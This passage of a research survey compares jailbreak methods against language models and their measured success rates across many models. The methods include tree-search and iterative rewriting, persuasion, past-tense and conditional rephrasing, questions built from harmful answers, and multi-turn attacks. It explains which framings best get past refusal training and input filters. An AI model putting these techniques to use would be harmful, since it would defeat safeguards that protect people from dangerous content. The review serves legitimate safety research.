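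Mehrotra and colleagues have stronger evidence that the search matters. They attacked GPT-4 Turbo with 50 requests and varied only the search procedure. TAP succeeded on 84% of the requests, with an average of 22.5 queries. With one variant per round instead of four, it succeeded on 48%, despite being repeated up to 40 times per request and using more queries on average (33.1). Without the relevance check, it succeeded on 72% and averaged 55.4 queries. Choosing among several variants after seeing the target's replies therefore seems to help much more than revising a single one.

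*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides the most even comparison of the methods, giving PAIR, TAP and PAP 25 tries each per request. TAP did best overall and PAP worst, as one would expect if feedback helps, but PAP tended to do better on the better-protected targets. Replacing the judge inside PAIR with stronger and weaker ones hardly changed the share of requests broken within 25 tries, so the judge's scores seem to add little to the attacker's rewriting. The attacker could still read the target's replies in this test.

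Sending a prompt that search found on one model unchanged to another model also helps isolate the effect of wording. Of 49 TAP prompts that worked on Vicuna, 20 also worked on GPT-4o, seven on GPT-4, four on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2 7B. None of 50 GCG prompts built on Vicuna worked on GPT-4o or GPT-4. The search did not involve the new targets, so the wording itself must explain some of TAP's success on them, though these prompts had already worked on one model.

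PAIR often does more than paraphrase a request. Chao and colleagues gave the attacker one of three approaches: role play, logical appeal or an appeal to authority. Role play alone produced 82 of PAIR's 88 successes on Vicuna. Many of these prompts probably put the request inside an invented scenario, so PAIR's results are better evidence about framing than about small changes in wording.

Fluent prompts are harder to filter. Chao and colleagues tested PAIR and GCG against the same defences, a control that the 2026 audit of input defences lacked. On Vicuna, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in the prompt, cut GCG's rate to 5% and PAIR's to 39%. The difference was smaller on GPT-3.5, where the perplexity filter cut PAIR's rate from 51% to 17%.

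### Results across ten models

The original tests of these methods are now dated. In the final version of their paper, from 2024, Chao and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4 and 73% to Gemini Pro, but only 4% to Llama 2 and none to Claude 2. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) reports a broader comparison, which tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using 200 requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o scored the replies, Llama Guard was the second judge, and human reviewers settled disagreements. The rates below are percentages, apparently of the 200 original requests, since every figure is a multiple of half a point.

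| Model | Year | PAIR | PAP | BON | Flip | LLM-Adaptive | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 26.5 | 5.0 | 35.5 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 37.0 | 39.0 | 11.0 | 19.5 | 97.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | 47.5 | 61.5 | 26.5 | 51.0 | 0.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 51.0 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 49.0 | 96.0 | 79.5 |
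| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 54.0 | 63.5 | 38.0 | 80.5 | 99.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 54.5 | 33.5 | 4.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 42.5 | 62.0 | 95.0 | 70.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 79.5 | 60.0 | 23.0 | 26.0 | 91.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 80.0 | 66.0 | 10.0 | 73.5 | 95.0 | 64.5 |

PAIR's success rate ranged from 14.0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 80.0% on Qwen3-235B. Both models date from 2025, so a recent release date does not guarantee robustness. Xu and colleagues suggest that o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted attacks well because they were trained to reason about safety rules, extensively tested by attackers and protected by several layers of safeguards, but they did not test these explanations separately. None of the ten models belongs to the 2026 generation, which includes Claude Opus 4.8 and the Fable models.

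Xu and colleagues class BON and Flip as token-level attacks. BON makes repeated random changes to the surface of the text, and Flip reorders it. Neither produces an optimised string, and Flip involves no search, so they are closer to encodings than to GCG, which Xu and colleagues did not run. LLM-Adaptive is closer to GCG than either, because it combines a search over tokens with prompt-level text. PAIR succeeded more often than BON on every model, but less often than Flip on three, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on at least 91% of requests for six models and at most 5% for the other four. PAIR succeeded on 54.5% of requests for one of those four, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

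ActorBreaker, which works towards the harmful goal over a conversation of up to 20 turns, succeeded more often than PAIR on seven of the ten models. Its relative advantage was largest on the two models most resistant to PAIR: 53.0% against 16.5% on o1-mini, and 35.5% against 14.0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues point out that most alignment data consist of short, single-turn exchanges. A multi-turn attack also spreads the request across several messages, so the model may fail to refuse because no single message looks harmful rather than because it misses a rewording.

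PAP did almost as well as PAIR, with a mean of 48.6% against 50.2%, and on Llama 3 8B it used less than a fifth as many tokens. PAP uses no feedback, so much of the success may come from framing and repetition. However, Xu and colleagues kept each method's original settings and did not equalise the number of tries. They also found that PAIR's results vary a good deal from run to run. When they generated ten PAIR prompts for each of 12 questions, nine of the questions had both successes and failures.

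These rates are hard to compare with those in other papers. Mazeika and colleagues showed that changing only the length of the target's replies could shift success rates by up to 30% when a string-matching rule judged them, and Xu and colleagues used different judges from Chao and colleagues. The rates also depend on the requests. HarmBench has been public since early 2024, so newer models may have been trained on its requests. On a new set chosen to overlap with HarmBench as little as possible, PAIR's success rate rose to 36% on o1-mini and 32% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about twice the earlier rates, and LLM-Adaptive's rose from 0% to 74% on Qwen2.5-Max. PAIR's rate fell from 67.5% to 58% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the new requests were not simply easier.

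To see how much could be explained by exposure to the benchmark, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench, presumably with refusals as the answers. This is nearly a direct test of how refusal training generalises.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B before | After | Mistral 7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BON | 20 | 4 | 46 | 4 |
| Flip | 49 | 28 | 32 | 2 |
| PAIR | 51 | 50 | 96 | 44 |
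| PAP | 75 | 42 | 80 | 20 |
| ActorBreaker | 78.5 | 60 | 76 | 58 |

On Qwen, the training greatly reduced BON's success but made no real difference to PAIR's. On Mistral it reduced both, but BON's by a much larger proportion. These results fit the idea that refusal carries over more easily to a scrambled copy of a known request than to a rewritten one. The large drops for PAP show that the training also worked against some fluent prompts. Only the big differences deserve much weight, because some of the starting values disagree with the main results. PAIR's starting success rate on Mistral, for example, is 96% here but 79.5% in the main results.

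### The relative capability of attacker and target

An attack that relies on a model's writing should succeed more often when the model writes better. Panfilov and colleagues tested this on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They first removed the refusal training from 22 open models so that they would agree to act as attackers. The 29 targets, which included closed models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept their refusal training. Each pair was tested on 50 HarmBench requests, and the success rate is the share of requests that the attacker got the target to answer within about 25 tries. For each pair, they kept the result of the most successful attack among PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, a multi-turn method.

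They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose roughly in a straight line with its score. For each target, they then related success to the gap between the two scores. If $a$ and $t$ are the shares of questions that the attacker and the target answer correctly, the gap is

$$\delta = \text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

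and the fitted relation is

$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\delta + b.$$

The slope $k$ measures how strongly success depends on the gap, and $b$ sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. On a percentage scale, the relation is an S-shaped curve.

To forecast attack success for future models, Panfilov and colleagues used median values of $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. With these values, the formula predicts that an attacker that scores 62%, like the best in the study, would succeed on about 71% of requests against a target that scores 38%, 31% against one that also scores 62%, and 7% against one that scores 82%.

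The direction of this relation is more reliable than the success rates the formula predicts. The paper's appendix gives a separate fit for each of 27 targets. Without the four early Llama models that the forecast leaves out, the median slope is 1.45 and the median intercept is 1.23. With these values, the predicted success rate would be about 77% when attacker and target are equally capable, and 44% where the forecast formula gives 7%. The higher figures agree better with the finding that attackers remain highly effective as long as they match the target's capability. Human attackers may therefore lose their effectiveness against more capable models later than the formula implies.

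Capability also does not replace refusal training. When attacker and target are equally capable, the fits for individual targets give an attack success rate of about 94% against Qwen2.5-7B but only 2% against Llama 2 7B. The Llama fit is rough, but even much stronger attackers rarely succeeded against that model. All three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B were far more robust than their test scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues note that Llama 2 tended to refuse too much and that Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

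Outside the Llama 2 family, the relation is weakest for some of the most capable targets. It explained 82% of the variation in success on Qwen2.5-32B but only 29% on o3 and 31% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every attacker in the study was less capable than those last two targets. MMLU-Pro is also only a proxy for skill in attack or defence, so a weaker model trained to write jailbreaks could do better than its score suggests. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering. This might reflect an ability to persuade, but the study does not establish a cause.

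Success depends on the capability gap between the attacker and the target, so an unchanged deployed model can become easier to break when someone releases a stronger open model to use as the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest their existing systems after such releases.

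## Ordinary rephrasings: paraphrase, tense and questions built from answers

Attacks like PAIR and TAP keep rewording a request until the target model complies. They show that a successful wording exists, but not how unusual it has to be. In two studies from 2024, a language model instead reworded harmful requests without seeing the target's replies or being told to get around refusals. Many of the reworded requests read like questions an ordinary user might type, so they test more directly how far refusal training generalises.

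### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench into a question about the past. The Moon request might become a question about how people used to persuade readers that the landing was a fake. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a short instruction with three examples and used random sampling to get 20 different rewordings of each request. They left out known tricks, such as telling the target model to begin its reply with "Sure", because they wanted to expose a gap in generalisation rather than build the strongest possible attack.

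The figures below are percentages of the 100 requests. A reworded request counts as broken if at least one of the 20 tries got a harmful answer. GPT-4 judged the answers in every column except the last.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, Llama-3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 | 47 |
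| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 | 51 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 | 65 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 | 56 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 | 50 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 | 50 |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Llama-3 8B did best, but it ran with a system prompt instructing it to avoid harmful content, while the other models in the main comparison used their defaults.

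Because the attack gets twenty rewordings of each request, its first try is a fairer comparison with a direct request. On GPT-4o, the first past-tense question succeeded for 57% of requests, against 1% for direct requests. Success began to level off after about ten tries and ended at 88%. If every request had had the same independent 57% chance on each try, ten tries would have broken practically all of them. The requests therefore seem to differ a great deal, with most succeeding almost at once and a few failing in every rewording. More tries can still help, at least on other requests. With 100 tries each, the attack succeeded on GPT-4o for all 50 requests taken from AdvBench, an older benchmark.

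For most models, putting requests in the past tense worked almost every time when they concerned hacking, fraud, economic harm or government decisions, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the last three categories contain more conspicuous words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. The attack also worked less well on very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event, than on requests for general knowledge. This makes sense, since general knowledge is easier to request through a question about the past.

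The choice of judge changes the rates considerably, as the last column shows. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the study's judging method on GPT-4o-mini and found that human labels confirmed only 40% of its positive verdicts. The replies they used were hard to judge because outright refusals had been excluded. But even with the stricter Llama judge, the past tense raised success on GPT-4o from 1% to 65%.

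With GPT-4 as judge, the future tense was less effective than the past tense on every model. The relative difference was largest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the future tense succeeded 5% of the time and the past tense 53%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future or about hypothetical events, giving models more practice at refusing them. Alternatively, they suggest that models may treat a question about the future as a sign of intent and a question about the past as harmless history. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because either would produce the same rates.

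The results on OpenAI's o1 models fit the second hypothesis somewhat better. These models reason in writing before they answer, and OpenAI trained them to reason about its usage policies. In successful attacks, the summary of the reasoning often described the request as potentially harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was historical. The reasoning did not greatly reduce the success rate, but the answers tended to be less specific. For example, some gave general advice on how to write an article instead of the article itself.

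The weakness to past-tense requests also affected the filters OpenAI placed in front of the o1 models, which blocked an average of 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had no access to the filters and had not tried to evade them.

### Tense or sentence form?

A past-tense rewording changes more than the tense. The JailbreakBench requests are commands, and GPT-3.5 Turbo turned them into questions. It could also drop the requested output, so that a command to write a guide became a question about what people did. The study did not test present-tense questions, so its comparison with direct requests can't show how much the tense contributes. The comparison between past and future isolates the effect of tense better, since both versions are questions.

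Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) add the missing control in *Mood Matters*. They had Llama-3.3-70B write seven versions of each JailbreakBench request, including a statement, a conditional, and questions in the present, past and future. They then tested 16 open models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model ten tries at each version and used WildGuard, a model that classifies harmful content, to judge the responses.

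The conditional form was the most successful of the seven versions on all 16 models. For the Moon request, it might be "What would someone write if they wanted readers to doubt the landing?" Compared with the original command, the conditional raised the share of requests that got past refusal by between 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). Because the same version was the most successful on every model, these increases are less likely to be exaggerated by picking the most successful version after seeing the results. Larger models were not reliably safer. In three families, Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek, the gap between the command and the conditional was wider for the larger model.

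Klerings and colleagues also give counts for a smaller model, Gemma-2 2B, with one response to each prompt. It answered none of the 100 harmful commands and only two of the statements, but it answered 11 questions in the present tense, 12 in the future and 17 in the past. It also answered 21 requests that used a noun in place of the verb, and 24 conditionals. Most of the increase seen with past-tense questions also appeared with present-tense ones, and the six additional answers are too few to show much on one small model. The model almost never answered the statements, so avoiding a command is not enough by itself.

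*PAST2HARM* (2026), which applies past-tense rewording to models that handle images as well as text, also suggests that tense only partly explains why the attack works. The attack worked much less well when a fixed rule replaced the verbs in a request than when GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o rewrote the request. A model's rewrite can make the request sound like a historical enquiry, and this framing seems to matter more than the tense itself.

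### Questions built from answers

Addepalli and colleagues compared two general ways to produce questions near a seed request, rather than choosing a particular grammatical form. They generated about 1,000 prompts per seed with each method. The simpler method asks GPT-4o to paraphrase the seed.

The other method, Response Guided Question Augmentation (ReG-QA), builds new questions from answers to the seed. A model without safety training first writes many answers to the seed, each about 200 words long. Addepalli and colleagues keep those that are long enough and that a judge considers harmful. GPT-4o then receives one of these answers, without the seed, and writes ten questions that would lead to it.

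Generating an answer first matters because the answer contains details that the seed doesn't. An answer to the Moon request might claim that the flag waved although the Moon has no wind. A question built from that answer could ask why the flag moved, which no paraphrase of the original request would do. The question is more specific than the seed and leaves out the intent to mislead readers.

To show how common the failures are, Addepalli and colleagues count the seeds for which at least 1, 10 or 100 of the 1,000 prompts succeeded. The figures in the table below are percentages of the 100 JailbreakBench seeds. The second column shows how many seeds succeeded at least once when repeated unchanged 100 times.

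| Model | Seed, 100 tries | Questions from answers: at least 1 / 10 / 100 succeed | Paraphrases: at least 1 / 10 / 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 89 / 68 / 8 | 67 / 38 / 6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 2 | 91 / 50 / 2 | 53 / 24 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3 | 89 / 68 / 13 | 68 / 33 / 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40 | 99 / 89 / 53 | 92 / 84 / 69 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 50 | 96 / 76 / 27 | 88 / 80 / 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 70 | 97 / 79 / 40 | 91 / 90 / 75 |

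GPT-4o, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 refused nearly every seed even when they received it many times, but at least one plain paraphrase succeeded for more than half of the seeds. Questions built from answers did even better, especially at the threshold of ten. On the three models that answered many seeds directly, paraphrases did better than these questions at the threshold of 100, because a model that doesn't reliably refuse the seed will also answer many close variants of it.

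Addepalli and colleagues think the more robust models may have been trained on the JailbreakBench seeds, which are public. If so, the table shows that refusal training on known examples generalises to most close paraphrases of them, but to fewer of the questions that introduce new material.

GPT-4o gave harmful answers to an average of only 22 per 1,000 paraphrases and 36 per 1,000 questions built from answers. But the first past-tense question drew a harmful answer from the same model for 57% of requests. Although the two studies used different judges, that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Sentence form may explain some of it, since several of the published paraphrases are still commands with a few synonyms swapped.

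In another test, Addepalli and colleagues used the models' default randomness and counted a prompt as successful only if at least three of four replies were harmful. On GPT-4, paraphrases broke 41% of seeds and questions built from answers broke 82%. For GPT-3.5 the rates were 66% and 93%, and for Gemma-2 27B they were 36% and 82%.

The advantage of questions built from answers over paraphrases varied by topic. On GPT-4, paraphrases broke one of the ten seeds about physical harm, while the questions broke all ten. Paraphrases already broke eight of the ten about hacking, which left less room for improvement. Disinformation seeds were the hardest to break, with three of ten broken, as they also tended to be in the past-tense study. Seeds about sexual content were not hard to break here, and the questions broke nine of the ten.

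Addepalli and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the procedure with Gemini models in both steps and without selecting answers for length or harmfulness. On Gemma-2 9B, at least one question succeeded for 88% of seeds, compared with 91% in the original version.

### Distance from the seed

A question built from an answer can ask for something different from the original request, or seed. One seed asked for a Facebook post about how to bribe a university official, but a question that succeeded on Gemma-2 27B asked only what part a relative might play in such a scheme. The answer could be harmful without being the requested post, and the judge would still count it as a success because it did not see the seed.

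Addepalli and colleagues address this by measuring the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each question and its seed. On GPT-3.5, the success rate fell as they required greater similarity. It was still close to 80% for questions with a similarity of at least 0.7, and above that threshold questions built from answers succeeded much more often than paraphrases.

Part of the fall may occur because a stricter requirement leaves fewer questions per seed, which makes it less likely that at least one succeeds. The curve therefore doesn't prove that questions closer to the seed are less dangerous, though the robust models' better resistance to paraphrases suggests they are.

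The questions are at least ordinary in form. They average 101 characters, compared with 86 for the seeds and 502 for PAIR's prompts. GPT-4o was shown successful prompts from several attacks and picked the question built from an answer as the most natural and direct for 96% of the seeds tested. A defence that looks for strange text therefore finds little to detect, as a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo confirmed. The table gives the percentage of seeds broken under three defences: deleting words that are not in a dictionary, swapping words for synonyms, and SmoothLLM.

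| Attack | No defence | Non-dictionary words removed | Synonyms substituted | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from answers | 95 | 88 | 84 | 82 |
| PAIR | 71 | 18 | 21 | 5 |
| GCG | 47 | 9 | 15 | 0 |

GCG's collapse is expected because its strings are fragile. PAIR's collapse is more interesting because PAIR also writes fluent English. Its prompts are about five times as long and often set up an elaborate scenario, and such a scenario may depend on its exact wording more than a short question does.

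The comparison probably favours the questions, however. Each seed had up to 1,000 of them, and only one had to get past the defence, whereas the archive normally has one prompt per seed for PAIR and for GCG. Addepalli and colleagues also used other models in place of the Llama models in JailbreakBench's defences and judge. The small drop from 95% to 82% is more informative than the gap with PAIR, because both figures are for the questions.

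Why should details from an answer help at all? Addepalli and colleagues picture a safety-trained model as a classifier in front of a model that would answer anything. Suppose that a set $S$ of the tokens in the seed is what makes the classifier respond. A paraphrase $Q$ keeps the meaning of those tokens, so their embeddings still lie mostly in the space that the classifier learned to block,

$$\text{span}\{\text{Enc}(Q,j) : j \in S\},$$

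where $\text{Enc}(Q,j)$ is the embedding of token $j$ in the context of the whole question. A question built from an answer adds a further set of tokens, $S''$, and its embeddings span the larger space

$$\text{span}\{\text{Enc}(Q,j) : j \in S \cup S''\}.$$

Safety training may never have covered the added part. They did not test this intuition, and it doesn't explain why some close paraphrases also succeed, but it fits the finding that new details helped most against models that already refused the seeds.

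### Writing a question but refusing to answer it

GPT-4o refused nearly all the seed questions, but when given a harmful answer, it readily wrote questions that would lead to it. Some of those questions then jailbroke GPT-4o itself. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that safety training from question to answer does not carry over to going from answer to question.

The training methods make this plausible. Supervised fine-tuning and preference learning change the probability of a reply given a harmful question. Neither trains the probability of a question given a harmful reply, unless a developer adds such examples. Addepalli and colleagues compare the failure to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A.

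It is less clear that GPT-4o should have refused. The harmful text was already in the prompt, and a question adds little to it. A content moderator or a researcher might also have good reasons to ask for one. The asymmetry is therefore weaker evidence of bad generalisation than a harmful answer would be. It still means that an attacker can use a well-protected model to write the prompts, although the attack doesn't depend on this, since a model without safety training can write the questions just as well.

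### The same request as a different task

SG-Bench tests the difference between producing and recognising harmful text more systematically. Mou and colleagues collected 1,442 harmful requests and gave each one to the model both unchanged and wrapped in six well-known jailbreak techniques. They also asked the model to choose between a harmful answer and a refusal, and to judge whether a given answer was safe. The wording of the request stays mostly the same while the task around it changes. The table gives failure rates in percent for seven of the 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

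| Model | Plain request | Jailbreak techniques | Choosing the better answer | Judging an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0 | 23.6 | 20.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 2.0 | 25.1 | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.7 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 40.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 11.8 | 56.2 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1 | 7.4 | 66.1 | 43.0 |

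Every model refused almost all the plain requests, so that column is of little use for predicting how a model will do elsewhere. A model can evidently be good at refusing without being good at recognising what it should refuse, since the two Llama models resisted the jailbreak techniques better than any other open model in the table but did worst at choosing the safer answer.

However, random guessing between two answers would fail half the time, and Llama 2 7B's failure rate is close to that, so it may just have been bad at multiple-choice questions. The test also counts refusals as failures. Llama 2 13B failed on 31.6% of questions, and 13.9 percentage points of that were refusals to choose.

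Mou and colleagues then added a system prompt that gave the model the role of a responsible assistant. This made the jailbreak techniques less effective on all 13 models and cut Mistral 7B's failure rate from 47.1% to 26.4%. Adding three harmless worked examples to that prompt brought Mistral 7B's rate back up to 43.0%. The examples raised failure rates on all ten open models but not on the three proprietary ones, so examples of ordinary helpfulness seem to have been enough to weaken refusal in the open models.

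Asking models to reason before choosing the better answer made 11 of the 13 worse. Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate rose from 4.3% to 13.9%. Mou and colleagues suspect that a model may write harmful content while reasoning, which then biases its choice. These models had no special training to reason about safety, so the result doesn't carry over directly to later reasoning models.

Mou and colleagues tried to explain the failures in general by using gradients to estimate which words most influenced the model. In their examples, influence moved from the harmful request to the surrounding instructions as the prompt became more complex. That could explain failures under templates and multiple-choice formats, but it is a poor explanation for failures on a short question in the past tense, which has no surrounding instructions.

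### Do the rephrasings still work?

The best-known result for the past-tense attack, on GPT-4o, has been reproduced. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn published descriptions of 30 jailbreak attacks into working code. Its version of the past-tense attack succeeded on 83.9% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 88% originally.

They also ran all 30 attacks on ten models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Attacks that only reword the request had the lowest average success rate of any type, at 39.3%. The average was 60.1% for attacks that wrap the request in a story or role, and 66.0% for those that wrap it in code or another formal structure. Only three of the 30 attacks were rewordings, so their average is weak evidence about rewording in general. None of the 30 was a gradient-based search like GCG, so the ranking doesn't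 compare rewording with meaningless strings.

In a joint exercise with Anthropic in the summer of 2025, OpenAI tested more recent models on 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 variations (*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, OpenAI, 2025). Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally robust, but rephrasing in the past tense was their greatest weakness. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more consistently vulnerable to it.

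Reasoning alone can't explain o3's advantage, because o1 also reasoned and the two Claude models had reasoning switched on in most tests. OpenAI may have had more opportunity to fix the problem, since the past-tense study had been public for a year by then and the questions came from OpenAI's own internal tests. OpenAI's account of the differences is also qualitative, and it found that the automatic grader made many errors, which were more common for the Claude models.

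Two of OpenAI's examples show why the grading is difficult. When asked which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past, both Claude models listed tactics such as segregation laws, propaganda and pseudoscience. OpenAI presents this as a failure, but much of the list could come from a school history book. In the other example, o4-mini explained in detail how restaurant owners used to hide problems from health inspectors and falsify their records. The change of tense hardly reduced the harm, because the same methods would work today. A success rate counts both cases as successful attacks, even though the past tense can either turn a harmful request into a reasonable question about history or leave it just as useful to a wrongdoer.

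Huang and colleagues looked for this kind of drift across 11 jailbreak methods and 12 Llama and GPT models. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply fully answered the original request. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models than on older ones in the same family. Some methods that restate, break up or repeatedly optimise a request did far worse than their inventors had reported, because the target model had complied with a request that no longer matched the original.

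*PAST2HARM* extends the past-tense rephrasing to image generators and reports a success rate of 26% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 with two queries per request. As in the original study, the effect depended on the subject, and the past tense barely increased compliance for some kinds of sexual content.

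## Results on the frontier models of 2026

Most of the rates so far describe models from 2025 or earlier. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence attacked three newer Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fable 5 dates from June 2026 and Fable 5.1 from September. Anthropic also offers each Fable model to vetted customers under the name Mythos, with the same weights but looser filters on biology and cybersecurity. Testing Mythos therefore comes closer to measuring the model without its filters.

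### Four families of attack

The study's 7,826 harmful requests fall into ten categories and range from malware and fraud to insults and medical advice. An uncensored open model wrote the prompts for three of the four attack families: TAP, PAIR and PAP. In TAP and PAIR, it also received feedback from the target. The fourth family, H4RM3L, consists of six fixed ways to transform a request. Franco calls it static obfuscation, but only some of the transformations obscure the text. Base64, ciphers and splitting the request into pieces do so, while a role-play template and an encyclopaedia-article frame leave it readable.

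The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced a harmful reply, which at least four of five judge models had to confirm.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR), partial runs | 7.66 | 4.70 | not run |
| One-shot persuasion (PAP) | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Static obfuscation (H4RM3L) | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |
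| TAP and PAP combined | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |

TAP and PAP each made one attempt per request, a whole search for TAP and a single prompt for PAP, so their success rates are also shares of requests. H4RM3L made six attempts per request, which lowers its rates in this comparison, but too little to matter. Even if every success had come on a different request, it would have succeeded on only about 1% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of requests to Fable 5.

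Scrambled text used to work better on Anthropic's models. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, Flip succeeded on about a quarter of the requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The well-known encodings have almost stopped working on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, although the results are not directly comparable because H4RM3L does not include Flip. The readable templates also failed, so fluent English was not enough. In nearly all the successful attacks, the attacker had written the prompt for that particular request.

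In Franco's breakdown by step, more than half of TAP's successes came at the first step (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1), when the attacker had presumably not yet seen a reply. Later steps added fewer and fewer successes. The totals in this breakdown differ somewhat from the confirmed ones.

Franco read a random sample of the harmful replies that PAP drew from Fable 5.1 and that all five judges had confirmed. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. In one, the model declined because the behaviour would be emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Franco counts this reply as a jailbreak because the user still gets the substance. That seems right if the list is detailed enough to use, but a short list of warning signs could be a good answer to a worried relative.

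### Replies that came back empty

The study's main finding comes from setting aside the attempts that drew an empty reply. Because an empty reply can't be harmful, the overall rate is a product of two quantities:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr(\text{reply}) \times \Pr(\text{harmful} \mid \text{reply}).$$

Franco gives the overall rate and the rate among replies for each family. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of attempts that got a reply. All figures are percentages.

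| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP: attempts with a reply | 84 | 52 | 72 |
| TAP: harmful, among replies | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| PAP: attempts with a reply | 98 | 61 | 80 |
| PAP: harmful, among replies | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

Among attempts that received a reply, tree search (TAP) succeeded at similar rates on all three models. Fable 5's advantage under TAP came almost entirely from the 48% of attempts that received no reply. Persuasion, by contrast, succeeded about three times as often among replies on Fable 5.1 as on Opus 4.8, and nearly 14 times as often as on Fable 5. Franco concludes that the models differ in how well they resist framing, but hardly at all in how well they resist search.

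The evidence for the persuasion half of this conclusion is stronger than for the search half. Each model's rate covers only the requests it replied to, so the three rates describe different sets of requests. If Fable 5 left the most dangerous half of the TAP prompts blank, its 9.7% comes from a milder set than Opus 4.8's 10.1%, and the match may be partly a coincidence. But blank replies can't easily explain the persuasion gap. Fable 5's overall PAP rate would equal Fable 5.1's only if Fable 5 had given harmful answers to about 18% of the prompts it left blank, and it gave them to just 0.7% of the prompts it replied to.

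It is also unclear what caused the empty replies. They are not written refusals, which count as non-empty replies. Franco treats them as the model declining to engage, but a filter could also have stopped the exchange. The study did not model the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that surround a product, but it reached the models through a standard interface for outside users, and the public version of Fable 5 comes with classifiers that block some requests about cybersecurity and biology. The Fable results may therefore describe the model together with some of its filters.

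Cybersecurity filters can't account for most of Fable 5's empty replies. Cybersecurity requests make up about 9% of the set, so blocking all of them would explain only about a fifth of the empty replies. But filters may still have contributed to Fable 5's lower rates. In its own automated assessment, Anthropic found that Mythos 5, the same model with looser filters, showed about as much misaligned behaviour as Opus 4.8. That measure includes cooperation with misuse, but also deception and other behaviour that has little to do with jailbreaks.

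### Robustness by release and by kind of harm

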